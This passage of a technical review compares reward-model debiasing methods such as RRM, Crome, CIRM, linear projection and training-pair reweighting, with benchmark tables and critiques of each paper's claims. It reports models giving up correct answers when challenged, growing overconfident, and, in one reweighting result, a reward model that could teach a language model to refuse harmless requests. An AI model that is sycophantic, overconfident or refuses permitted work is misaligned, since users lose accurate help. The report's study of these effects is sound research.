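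The gain comes mostly from Chat-Hard. On Reasoning, the error rate rose from 5.4% to 9.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, where developers could also check answers directly. Another possible reason is that the new examples mainly train the model to judge relevance, and an incorrect program is as relevant to the prompt as a correct one.

They then used the reward models to train a language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and to choose the best of 64 responses. Win rates are percentages on AlpacaEval 2, and lengths are in characters.

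| Reward model | Use | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PairPM | DPO | 33.46 | 41.07 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.29 | 37.13 | 1,559 |
| RRM without ties | DPO | 51.73 | 43.24 | 1,722 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.49 | 43.31 | 1,723 |
| Ordinary PairPM | best of 64 | 40.52 | 57.62 | 2,992 |
| RRM | best of 64 | 62.82 | 63.03 | 1,770 |

These are large improvements, and the answers are much shorter. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from weakening unnamed features, because ODIN, which corrects only for length, achieved 15 of the 19 points that RRM gained with DPO.

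Removing the ties made no measurable difference here. The length-controlled win rate fell by 0.8 points, which is within sampling error, and the MT-Bench score rose slightly, from 8.31 to 8.44. This is surprising because the ties are the examples that most directly penalise a preference for style.

Liu and colleagues also warn that RRM can override preferences that should hold whatever the prompt is, such as a preference for safe responses over dangerous ones. It can label two off-topic responses as a tie even when only one is safe, and it can make an unsafe response the winner because it is on topic. They suggest filtering out such examples with a separate safety model, but did not do so in these experiments.

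### Crome rewrites one quality at a time

An egg recipe offered as an answer to a question about leaves is easy to reject. Srivastava and colleagues consider such examples too coarse, so they designed Crome to add pairs in which both responses are on topic and differ in one aspect of quality. They first released Crome in June 2025 and published a revised version at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

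For each preference pair, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) reads the prompt and both responses and names five attributes that matter for answering that prompt. For the leaves question these might include accuracy and clarity. The same model then lists what would strengthen or weaken each attribute, and uses the list to write two kinds of new response:

- a degraded version of the preferred response, which loses to the original. The short leaves answer might now claim that trees produce yellow pigment in autumn.
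- an upgraded version of the rejected response, which beats the original. The long leaves answer might lose its false claim about frost.

Rewriting both responses once for each of five attributes gives ten rewrites per pair, or about 600,000 for the 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs that Srivastava and colleagues used. The language model also checks whether each rewrite changed only the intended attribute.

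Crome creates ties by moving two responses to an unrelated prompt, much as RRM does. The two can be an original pair, or a response and its rewrite. Crome includes the second kind because rewriting a response to change one attribute can change others. If a clearer version is also longer, the reward model could learn from the pair to prefer length. Labeling the same two texts a tie under an unrelated prompt is meant to counter this.

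Finally, an ordinary reward model filters the new examples using the same 0.2 threshold as RRM. The training set ends up about 3.5 times its original size, close to RRM's.

### The loss for a tie

For a tied pair with a score gap d, the loss is the average of the losses for the two possible winners:

tie loss = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

The first loss has the derivative −(1 − σ(d)), as in ordinary BT training, and the second has the derivative σ(d). Half their sum is

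slope = σ(d) − ½

The loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, because its slope is negative when d is below 0, zero at 0 and positive above 0. At d = 0, both sigmoids are ½ and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. It rises to 1.13 at a gap of 2 and 2.51 at a gap of 5. The formula is the same for a PairPM, where d is the logit of the letter A minus the logit of the letter B.

The total loss should add the ties to the ordinary preference loss:

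total = sum over preference pairs of −log σ(d) + λ × sum of tie losses

with λ = 1 in these experiments. The formula that Srivastava and colleagues printed in June 2025 subtracts the tie losses instead, and the ICLR version repeats the mistake. Minimising the printed formula would drive the scores of tied responses apart without limit. The accompanying text says that the term should bring the gap close to zero, so this is almost certainly a misprint and not what they ran.

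A tie limits a length bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose a longer, upgraded response wins in one preference pair, and the same two texts also appear once as a tie. The tie counts as half a win, so the longer response has won 1.5 out of 2 comparisons, and a model that uses only length learns to give it a bonus of ln 3, about 1.10. Without the tie, the bonus would grow indefinitely.

This method has the same loophole as RRM. According to Srivastava and colleagues' 2025 version, a model that wrongly favours bullet points learns from the ties to favour them only in on-topic responses. The model is therefore still biased when it compares on-topic responses, which is where format bias matters.

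### PairPM and BT on three base models

Srivastava and colleagues trained PairPM and BT models on the same data, starting from three base models. This is the broadest comparison of the two so far. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy in percent.

| Base model | Design | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | PairPM | 81.22 | 82.54 | 87.84 |
| Gemma-2-9B | BT | 79.14 | 83.46 | 85.46 |
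| Qwen2.5-7B | PairPM | 78.18 | 82.04 | 83.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BT | 72.73 | 78.20 | 80.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B | PairPM | 53.75 | 66.23 | 70.69 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BT | 65.52 | 66.95 | 72.45 |

Neither the PairPM nor the BT design is better in general. The ordinary PairPM leads by 2 points on the larger Gemma model and by 5 on Qwen, but trails by 12 on the smaller Gemma model. On the larger Gemma model, the BT design moves ahead with RRM and falls behind again with Crome. The figures for that model average three training runs, which varied by less than a point. The other two base models had only one run each.

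The small PairPM did worse than guessing in every category except Chat. It may have had too little training data, because Liu and colleagues trained a PairPM from the same small base model on RLHFlow's much larger mixture, and it averaged 71.01%. The extra examples from RRM and Crome also helped the small PairPM far more than the small BT model.

The PairPM's lead on Reasoning in the RLHFlow experiment did not carry over either. Here the ordinary PairPM leads on Reasoning by 9 points with Qwen, but the BT model leads by 5 with the larger Gemma model and by 33 with the small one. With the larger Gemma model, the two designs differ only on less familiar data, since they score almost the same on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which resemble the training data (74.55% for the PairPM and 74.60% for the BT model).

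RRM also did less well here than in Liu and colleagues' original tests, raising the larger Gemma PairPM's score by 1.3 points instead of 3.5. Reasoning improved slightly this time and Safety fell from 77.5% to 74.7%, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Only Chat-Hard improved both times. The training data and some settings were different, so the category results probably depend as much on the data as on the method.

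### Where Crome loses to RRM

Crome scores higher than RRM on Safety and Reasoning in all six comparisons, by 6 to 12 points on Safety and 1 to 10 on Reasoning. It scores lower on Chat in five of the six, though by at most 2.2 points.

The Chat-Hard results matter more because many of the wrong responses there look good on the surface. Crome scores lower than RRM in three of the six comparisons.

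| Base model | Design | RRM, Chat-Hard | Crome, Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | PairPM | 71.05 | 72.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | BT | 69.15 | 65.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PairPM | 64.80 | 61.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BT | 59.65 | 58.66 |
| Gemma-2-2B | PairPM | 43.75 | 50.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BT | 49.34 | 53.62 |

The ICLR version adds results on RewardBench 2, where Crome averages 63.6%, RRM 62.0% and the ordinary model 58.0%. Crome's lead comes from factual accuracy (65.3% against 55.8% for RRM) and safety (66.7% against 57.3%). It does worse than both other models on mathematics (61.8%) and on following precise instructions (31.9%). A rewrite can easily damage accuracy or safety, so Crome's data probably covers them well. An instruction such as "use exactly three sentences" may be harder to capture with five general attributes.

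### Edits that should not matter

reWordBench, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, edits the prompts and responses in RewardBench in ways that should leave the correct choice unchanged. Some edits are mechanical, such as putting the text in quotation marks or adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typing errors, paraphrases and translation into Spanish and back. A third group targets particular tasks, for example by renaming the variables in a program or putting a jailbreak (text designed to get around safety training) before a harmful request. Wu and colleagues had not released their data, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark from the description. They report results for 23 edits.

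| Training | PairPM | BT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.97 | 61.48 |
| RRM | 64.68 | 65.69 |
| Crome | 72.71 | 69.81 |

These are average accuracies in percent for Gemma-2-9B, from the June 2025 version. All six models scored between 74.0% and 75.2% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, so ordinary validation data would not have revealed these differences.

Crome's PairPM did better than RRM's on 21 of the 23 edits, with an average gain of 9.1 points. Most of that gain came from a few edits. PairPM gained 28 to 51 points on three of the four jailbreak edits, and 24.5 points on the edit that swaps the usual answer formats in arithmetic problems. The median gain was still a substantial 5.6 points. The jailbreak gains may come more from better recognition of harmful content than from ignoring style.

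Crome's accuracy was 31.1 points below RRM's on one edit, which adds the incorrect program after the correct one and the correct program after the incorrect one. The added code never runs, so the right choice stays the same. Both responses now contain both programs and differ only in their order, so a model that has learned from rewrites to penalise any visible error may be less able to tell them apart.

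Crome was more accurate than RRM on both edited and unedited text, so its higher accuracy on edited text doesn't necessarily mean that the edits affect it less. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that accuracy falls from RewardBench to reWordBench by a relative 19.8% for Crome's PairPM and 21.5% for RRM's. By that measure, Crome's gain in robustness is fairly small.

### Which ties helped

Srivastava and colleagues tried two other kinds of tie. One pairs a response with a paraphrase of itself. The other, called causally aligned, rewrites the rejected response so that its content matches the preferred one's while its style stays the same. Both compare on-topic responses, so in principle they close the loophole left by unrelated prompts. The table shows the lead of each version of Crome's PairPM over RRM on RewardBench.

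| Ties added to the rewrites | Lead over RRM, points |
|---|---|
| none | 3.5 |
| unrelated prompt | 5.4 |
| paraphrase | 3.3 |
| causally aligned | 3.4 |
| unrelated prompt and causally aligned | 4.6 |

The rewrites alone provide about two-thirds of the gain. Srivastava and colleagues say that every kind of tie was better than none, but in these figures only the versions with unrelated prompts improved on RewardBench. On reWordBench the causally aligned ties did best, 12.5 points above RRM. The choice of ties therefore depends on whether the developer cares more about accuracy on clean text or robustness to edits.

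The other ties are probably less reliable because the rewriting is imperfect. If a paraphrase drops a detail, the tie label trains the reward model to treat that detail as irrelevant. Moving a response to an unrelated prompt avoids this because the text doesn't change.

### Direct tests of length

RewardBench accuracy is only indirect evidence about bias, and it can be misleading. In Liu and colleagues' results, the ordinary 9-billion-parameter PairPM averaged 80.6% on RewardBench, and the 2-billion-parameter one averaged 71.0%. Yet when each picked the best of eight answers, the larger model's choices were longer (an average of 3,072 characters, versus 2,264) and had a lower length-controlled win rate (36.9%, versus 44.2%).

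The ICLR version of Crome includes a more direct test, using only RewardBench pairs in which the correct response is shorter. The table gives accuracy in percent for the Gemma-2-9B PairPMs.

| Correct response shorter by at least | Pairs | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1,105 | 65.25 | 68.60 | 83.08 |
| 50 tokens | 970 | 64.38 | 67.99 | 83.20 |
| 100 tokens | 761 | 63.54 | 67.74 | 83.24 |

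Crome's accuracy on these pairs is nearly 18 points above the ordinary model's, compared with 7 points on RewardBench as a whole, and it doesn't fall as the difference in length grows. This suggests a weaker length bias. But Srivastava and colleagues don't give the same figures for pairs in which the correct response is longer, so nobody can calculate the accuracy gap used to test FiMi-RM. Refusals are also usually short, so many of these pairs may come from Safety, where Crome is better anyway.

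The results are less favourable for the language models trained with each reward model. Srivastava and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-IT with DPO and evaluated the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PairPM | 52.4 | 77.7 | 3,572 |
| ODIN | 41.5 | 38.5 | 1,866 |
| RRM | 56.2 | 79.6 | 3,774 |
| Crome | 59.9 | 78.5 | 3,445 |

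Crome has the best length-controlled win rate, but its answers are only 4% shorter than the ordinary model's. RRM's answers are 6% longer, but in Liu and colleagues' experiment RRM shortened answers by 29%. ODIN, which did well in that earlier experiment, has the lowest win rate here. RRM's effect on length therefore seems to depend heavily on the training data. Crome's resistance to length on RewardBench did little to shorten the answers.

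Best-of-N results are more consistent. Crome's choices beat RRM's in about two-thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties, with both 4 and 32 candidates, as judged by GPT-4 under instructions to focus on content. On harmful prompts from the safety benchmark WildGuardTest, the attack success rate rose with the number of candidates for every reward model. Going from 2 candidates to 32 raised it from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary model and by less with Crome, from 32.2% to 39.4%.

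Neither RRM nor Crome has been tested for format bias with matched pairs like those in the lists-to-emojis study. Liu and colleagues' tests with a planted prefix and emoji come closest. In another experiment, Srivastava and colleagues replaced the quality attributes with emojis, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice, then generated rewrites from those. Average RewardBench accuracy was 4.6 points lower than with Crome. This shows that the choice of attributes matters, but it doesn't measure how much Crome's scores change with format.

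### How much comes from the rewriting model

RRM needs only the original dataset, while Crome also draws on the knowledge of another language model. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from about 8 points to 3.2 on reWordBench, and Crome scored below RRM on Chat-Hard. The results support their claim that Crome works with a weaker rewriter, but also show that about half of its advantage depended on the stronger one.

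They also ask whether Crome simply copies the rewriting model's judgment, and argue that it doesn't because the trained reward models beat Gemini and Gemma on RewardBench by 2.9 and 2.2 points. This argument is weaker than it looks, because inserting an error into a good answer is easier than finding one in an unfamiliar answer. A language model can therefore produce reliable labels for pairs that it would struggle to judge, and the knowledge in those labels still comes from the rewriting model. In another control, they gave RRM up to 50% more data to match the cost of Crome's rewrites, and Crome remained ahead. Since this doesn't control for the knowledge Crome gets from the rewriting model, a better control would give RRM additional pairs labelled by Gemini.

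### When the rewrite changes more than quality

Crome also relies on the language model to separate quality attributes from spurious ones. In an example from the June 2025 version, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming. The attributes and their weights are accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). Format is a reasonable choice when the user has asked for a table, but including it means that Crome deliberately trains the reward model to respond to features that the paper lists as typical spurious attributes. If the language model is biased towards formatting, it could list format as a quality attribute for questions where format makes no difference. The ICLR abstract is more careful than the original. It describes the attributes as ones that are causally relevant or that "the oracle deems to be" so, where the oracle is the language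 model.

The theoretical argument for Crome also depends on clean rewrites. If a rewrite changes accuracy but not length, the difference in length is zero, and training can't attribute the preference to length. Assuming clean rewrites, along with several other simplifying assumptions, Srivastava and colleagues prove that the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. But the constants in their proof make the bound uninformative for Crome itself. With five quality attributes, the bound is at least 4.5 times the combined size of all the true coefficients, while a model that had learned nothing would be off by at most that combined size.

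Actual rewrites also break the assumption. In the global warming example, the language model made the rejected response more accurate by explaining how greenhouse gases trap heat and how darker surfaces absorb more sunlight. The new version was also noticeably longer and lacked the original's stray reference to a missing table, yet it passed the check that only accuracy had changed. Measuring length, lists and bold text before and after each rewrite would catch many of these changes, but it would miss changes in features the developer hadn't thought to measure.

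## Removing one bias and checking the others: the bias substitution study

A correction for length can work as intended and still make a language model worse, because training may then raise the score through a different feature. In the main experiment of *Reward Bias Substitution*, which is named after this outcome, a small language model learned to write shorter answers but also became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions.

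### Why other features move

The argument starts from the observation that spurious attributes are correlated with each other. For instance, hedging adds words, so answers that express doubt tend to be longer. If a reward model favours both length and confidence, the two preferences partly cancel out.

An invented example shows what can happen when a developer removes only one of them. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each unit of length and one for each unit of confidence, both measured in standard deviations. In the starting model's answers, the two features follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of −0.5. Training with a KL penalty (η = 1) then changes the averages by

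change in length = length bonus − 0.5 × confidence bonus

change in confidence = confidence bonus − 0.5 × length bonus

With both bonuses at 1, length and confidence each rise by 0.5. If the developer removes the length bonus, length falls by 0.5 and confidence rises by 1. The confidence bonus hasn't changed, but the length bonus no longer reduces confidence.

If the correlation is +0.5, the minus signs become plus signs, and removing the length bonus cuts the rise in confidence from 1.5 to 1. So the same correction to the same reward model has opposite side effects on the two starting models.

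*Reward Bias Substitution* proves a more general result. It classifies the effect of a correction by what happens to the language model trained with it:

| Quality of the answers | Other spurious attributes unchanged | Another spurious attribute changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better | success | contaminated success |
| The same | no effect | neutral substitution |
| Worse | overcorrection | harmful substitution |

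The proof fixes the reward model, the correction, the test responses and their true quality. It then constructs four starting models for which the correction leads to a success, a contaminated success, a substitution and an overcorrection, respectively. No score computed from the test responses, including accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, can distinguish these outcomes. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

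According to a companion theorem, developers can tell which outcome a correction produced if they measure quality and every spurious attribute in the answers of models trained with and without it. This is nearly true by definition, because these measurements define the outcomes. Nobody has a perfect measure of quality or a full list of spurious attributes. The classification is also so broad that if a length correction leads to fewer bulleted lists, that counts as a change in another attribute, even though the developer may welcome it.

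### A length penalty and its side effects

The researchers tested the idea by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a strong Skywork reward model. They subtracted λ points from the score for every 100 tokens and trained four models at each of three values of λ.

The study measured confidence by asking each model 1,000 trivia questions and having it state the probability that its answer was right. It measured sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user, by challenging the model's answers and counting how often the model gave up a correct one.

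| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers given up when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

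The penalty caused the loss of accuracy, since the models trained without it were as accurate as the starting model. Multiple-choice accuracy held steady, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the loss. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

The explanation for the damage is an inference. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier evidence that reward models favour confident answers, and argues that the penalty removed the hedging and left training to optimise for confidence. But the researchers didn't test whether this reward model gave higher scores to the trained models' more confident answers. They also didn't count refusals or measure the use of lists and bold text.

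The gap between stated confidence and trivia accuracy grew from 24 points without the penalty to 43 points at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 points of the 19-point increase, and higher confidence accounts for 4. An overly strong penalty might have damaged the model in some other way, so the case for calling this substitution instead of overcorrection depends on the 4-point rise in confidence.

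There was also little length bias to remove. Without a penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens. At λ = 4, they were about as long as the starting model's, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish clearly from chance. The damage is clear only at λ = 8, which pushed answers well below their original length, and even then the 95% interval for trivia accuracy is wide, from 29% to 52%. The experiment is stronger evidence against an excessive length penalty than against removing length bias.

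A separate analysis tested for a link between length and sycophancy. It used 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the post. A preference for short answers could therefore encourage sycophancy, but the link is only a correlation, and the training experiment found no clear sign of this effect.

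### Which biases a linear correction removes

Two of the researchers, Max Lamparth and Daniel Fein, also worked on *One Bias After Another*, which tests five reward models for several biases and tries the same kind of correction on them. Four were at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and the fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa. All five score one response at a time.

The correction removes a direction from the reward model's internal representation of a response. For length, the researchers fed in verbose and concise correct answers to the same mathematics questions. They averaged the final-layer representations of each group, subtracted the concise average from the verbose one, and rescaled the result to length 1. Calling this direction p and a new response's representation h,

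corrected representation = h − α(p·h)p

With α = 1, the correction removes the direction completely. If the last layer computes the score as w·h, the correction lowers the score by α(p·h)(w·p), which is α times the amount of the feature in the response times the weight the last layer gives it. The reward model needs no retraining.

The correction worked well for length. The older model's correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. A Skywork model had the opposite bias, penalising verbose answers, and the correction raised its correlation slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, which is the intended direction.

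The correction also reduced the penalty for expressing doubt in all five models. Before the correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Afterward, the models still scored direct answers higher than hedged ones on questions they had ranked correctly, but scored hedged answers higher on questions they had ranked incorrectly.

Results were more mixed when responses ended with a label such as "confidence: high". Ideally, a reward model would favour high confidence only when the answer is correct. For one Skywork model, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with the full correction. For another, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13, presumably because the removed direction also carried useful information. With the correction at half strength, the second model's correlation stayed at 0.35.

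*One Bias After Another* also reports that all five models favour answer options in particular places in a list. The correction significantly reduced this position bias in three of the models. It is different from the PairPM bias, which is towards the response shown first or second.

Removing a single direction couldn't reduce sycophancy without trade-offs, such as less agreement with users who were right. The researchers measured sycophancy by adding a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model had answered correctly. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Some of these errors may not be deference. With the older model, even a correct suggestion reduced agreement with the right answer to 60%, so changing the prompt may have disrupted its rankings.

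The scores also favoured or penalised text typical of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. *One Bias After Another* classes this bias as resistant too, because writing style is hard to separate from content.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length, doubt and answer-order corrections combined. The researchers conclude that accuracy didn't significantly degrade, but their statistical test allowed for a loss of up to 5 points.

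### Two length corrections under best-of-64

*Reward Bias Substitution* compares this projection with the calibration from Huang and colleagues. The section on length covers that calibration's effect on correlations within prompts. The test used the same five reward models to choose among 64 answers per prompt. The AlpacaEval columns give the length-controlled win rate against the uncorrected model's choices, so 50% means no change. The GSM8K columns give accuracy on math questions. All figures are percentages.

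| Reward model | AlpacaEval, calibration | AlpacaEval, projection | GSM8K, none | GSM8K, calibration | GSM8K, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4 | 54.4 | 32.8 | 32.3 | 36.4 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 48.7 | 46.2 | 71.5 | 67.9 | 71.3 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 50.1 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 48.2 | 51.7 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 71.9 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 51.2 | 51.8 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 65.7 |

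The projection beats the calibration in most cells, but its average gain on GSM8K comes entirely from the weak DeBERTa model. Removing a correlation also doesn't guarantee better answers. With the AllenAI model, the projection moved the correlation between score and length closer to zero but gave the worst AlpacaEval result in the table.

This isn't a neutral comparison, because Lamparth and Fein helped develop the projection. They also used the calibration at its default strength without tuning it. The experiment measured only length bias, so its results don't show whether the failures were overcorrections or substitutions.

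The same gap appears across the literature. The researchers reviewed 30 papers on corrections and found that none had measured enough to establish a clean success. For five, including both methods in the table, there is evidence that quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve, including the papers on FiMi-RM, RRM and Crome, report that the trained models improved but leave other features largely unmeasured. Crome's developers did measure refusals of harmless prompts in best-of-N, which rose by 0.1 to 0.7 points. The remaining thirteen don't isolate the effect on a trained model. Substitution is therefore possible in most of these methods, but this evidence doesn't show that it happened.

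### Muting neurons linked to style

Some corrections target several biases at once. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) change a reward model's internal activations while it scores a response. Their method, CIRM, addresses biases related to length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text.

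They ran 500 RewardBench examples through the reward model and recorded how strongly each neuron's activation correlated with each feature. For each feature, they selected the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations. When the model scores a new response, CIRM replaces those neurons' activations with their median values. These activations are then the same for a long response and a short one, although other neurons may still encode length.

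Shinoda and colleagues give an example similar to this report's leaves question. One answer about autumn colours is long and well formatted but includes a made-up "autumn hormone", and the other is short and correct. FsfairX, the BT model that Dong and colleagues released, scored the wrong answer −3.03 and the correct one −3.05. With CIRM, the scores were −3.13 and −3.06. This corrected the ranking, but under the BT formula the probability of preferring the wrong answer fell only from 50.4% to 48.4%.

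The effects on RM-Bench were similarly small. The table gives accuracy in percent for FsfairX and GRM, a BT model with 2 billion parameters. In the hard pairs, the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | none | 86.68 | 71.47 | 45.68 |
| GRM | length penalty | 84.00 | 71.56 | 51.25 |
| GRM | calibration | 69.52 | 70.20 | 66.96 |
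| GRM | CIRM | 86.18 | 71.87 | 47.59 |
| FsfairX | none | 88.43 | 75.74 | 49.82 |
| FsfairX | length penalty | 82.39 | 77.11 | 59.55 |
| FsfairX | calibration | 59.64 | 74.13 | 80.07 |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 88.95 | 75.74 | 49.04 |

CIRM raised GRM's accuracy on hard pairs by 2 points and slightly lowered FsfairX's. The calibration, by contrast, overcorrected FsfairX, which then did better when the correct response had the plainer style. This isn't visible in the overall average, which stayed at about 71%.

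CIRM also slightly worsened one of the biases it targeted. On RewardBench pairs where the better response had fewer paragraphs, accuracy fell by about one percentage point for each model. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the interventions for different biases interfere with each other. CIRM muted far fewer neurons in FsfairX than in GRM (0.085% of the total, against 1.7%), which may explain why FsfairX changed so little.

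They then used the reward models to label data for direct preference optimisation (DPO). Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose in all four combinations of reward model and language model, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. When Gemma trained on GRM's labels, however, the raw win rate fell by 0.6 points and the MT-Bench score fell from 8.01 to 7.89, although they describe the method as free of trade-offs. A simple length penalty gave higher length-controlled win rates than CIRM in all four settings, but its raw win rates were lower.

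Shinoda and colleagues also counted several features in the trained models' answers, which few other papers do. With GRM's labels, the length penalty shortened Gemma's answers by 22% and raised the average number of exclamation marks from 0.50 to 0.66. This looks like substitution between style features, but the effect is small and didn't appear with FsfairX. Bold text became less common under the penalty, so the penalty didn't increase every other style feature.

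### Reweighting the training pairs

Instead of editing a trained reward model, developers can change how much each preference pair counts in training. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, calculate the weights from each pair's estimated effect on RM-Bench. (They are a different group from the one behind HelpSteer2-Preference.)

They began with an ordinary BT model, built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on a Skywork dataset. By adding noise to further training steps, they sampled many slightly different versions of this model that still fit the data well. If the versions that do better on one training pair also tend to do better on RM-Bench's hard pairs, then giving that training pair more weight should improve accuracy on the hard pairs. They measure this by

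influence = −Cov(loss on the RM-Bench group, loss on the pair − average training loss)

where the covariance is over the sampled versions. A negative influence means that more weight on the pair lowers the loss on that group.

Using these influences for 74,508 training pairs, they solved for the smallest set of weight changes that would raise the loss on easy pairs and lower it on hard ones. They wanted a higher loss on easy pairs because a model that relies on style gets those pairs right for the wrong reason. The weights came out negative for 5.3% of the pairs, so they swapped the labels on those pairs and used the absolute value of the weight. Then they trained a new model from the same starting point.

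One version used three groups, for easy, normal and hard pairs. The other split each of these by task type, making fifteen groups. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, three groups | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
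| Reweighted, fifteen groups | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The three-group version gained 14.2 points on hard pairs and lost 14.0 on easy ones. In log-odds, the advantage of the more elaborate style fell from about 1.1 to 0.4, and the effect of being correct fell from about 0.9 to 0.8. So the model relied much less on style but became no better at recognising correct answers.

The effect also varied by task. Accuracy on hard pairs rose by 36 points for chat and 14 for mathematics but hardly changed for code.

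The worst side effect was on safety prompts that sound risky but deserve an answer. In the easy pairs of this kind, the right response is a detailed answer and the wrong one is often a short refusal. The reward model's accuracy on these pairs fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, though its overall RM-Bench accuracy hardly changed. A language model trained with this reward model could therefore learn to refuse harmless requests.

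Wang and colleagues traced much of this loss to training pairs in which the rejected response is a short refusal, and an ablation confirmed this. There were 2,112 such pairs, under 3% of the data. The reweighting had given these pairs less influence, presumably because the preferred response is usually longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that the result could be either an overcorrection for length or a shift towards rewarding refusals. Nobody trained a language model with the reweighted reward model, so its effect on a language model's answers is unknown.

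The headline gain also calls for caution because the researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result. Accuracy fell in both versions on RewardBench 2, which is a more independent test, although the researchers consulted it when choosing settings. The fifteen-group version did better on RM-Bench overall but lost more accuracy on RewardBench 2, which suggests some overfitting to RM-Bench.

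The weights mostly target length. Pairs whose preferred response was longer tended to lose weight, with a correlation of −0.23 between the difference in word count and the weight. Correlations with bullets, headings and numbered lists almost disappeared among pairs of similar length, so the result provides little evidence about format bias. Still, the method did more than penalise longer preferred responses. Reweighting by length alone overcorrected, making accuracy higher on hard pairs than on easy ones, and lowered the RewardBench 2 score much more than the method did. The weights from the 9-billion-parameter model also worked on the 2- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, and partly on Llama 3.1 8B.

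### What would change with a PairPM

The experiments on bias substitution, projection, CIRM and reweighting all used reward models that score one response at a time. None included a PairPM.

Reweighting would need the fewest changes, because the influence formula requires only a loss for each preference pair, which a PairPM has. Swapping a label works the same way for both designs. But the weights depend partly on the model that produced them, as the weaker transfer to Llama shows, so weights calculated with a BT model might not suit a PairPM.

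The projection needs a different direction for a PairPM than for a BT model. Instead of "this response is long", the direction has to represent "the first response is longer than the second", which changes sign when the responses swap places. Developers would have to find it from pairs shown in both orders. CIRM would also need to correlate neurons with differences between the two responses instead of counts in one. A PairPM may spread these comparisons over many neurons, in which case muting a few would have little effect.

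The impossibility theorem covers rewards that assign one number to each response, as a PairPM does when it compares every response with a fixed anchor. It doesn't directly cover a knockout tournament, where a response has no fixed reward. Substitution could still happen there, because a PairPM that stops favouring length can still favour confidence or bold text, which would affect which response wins.
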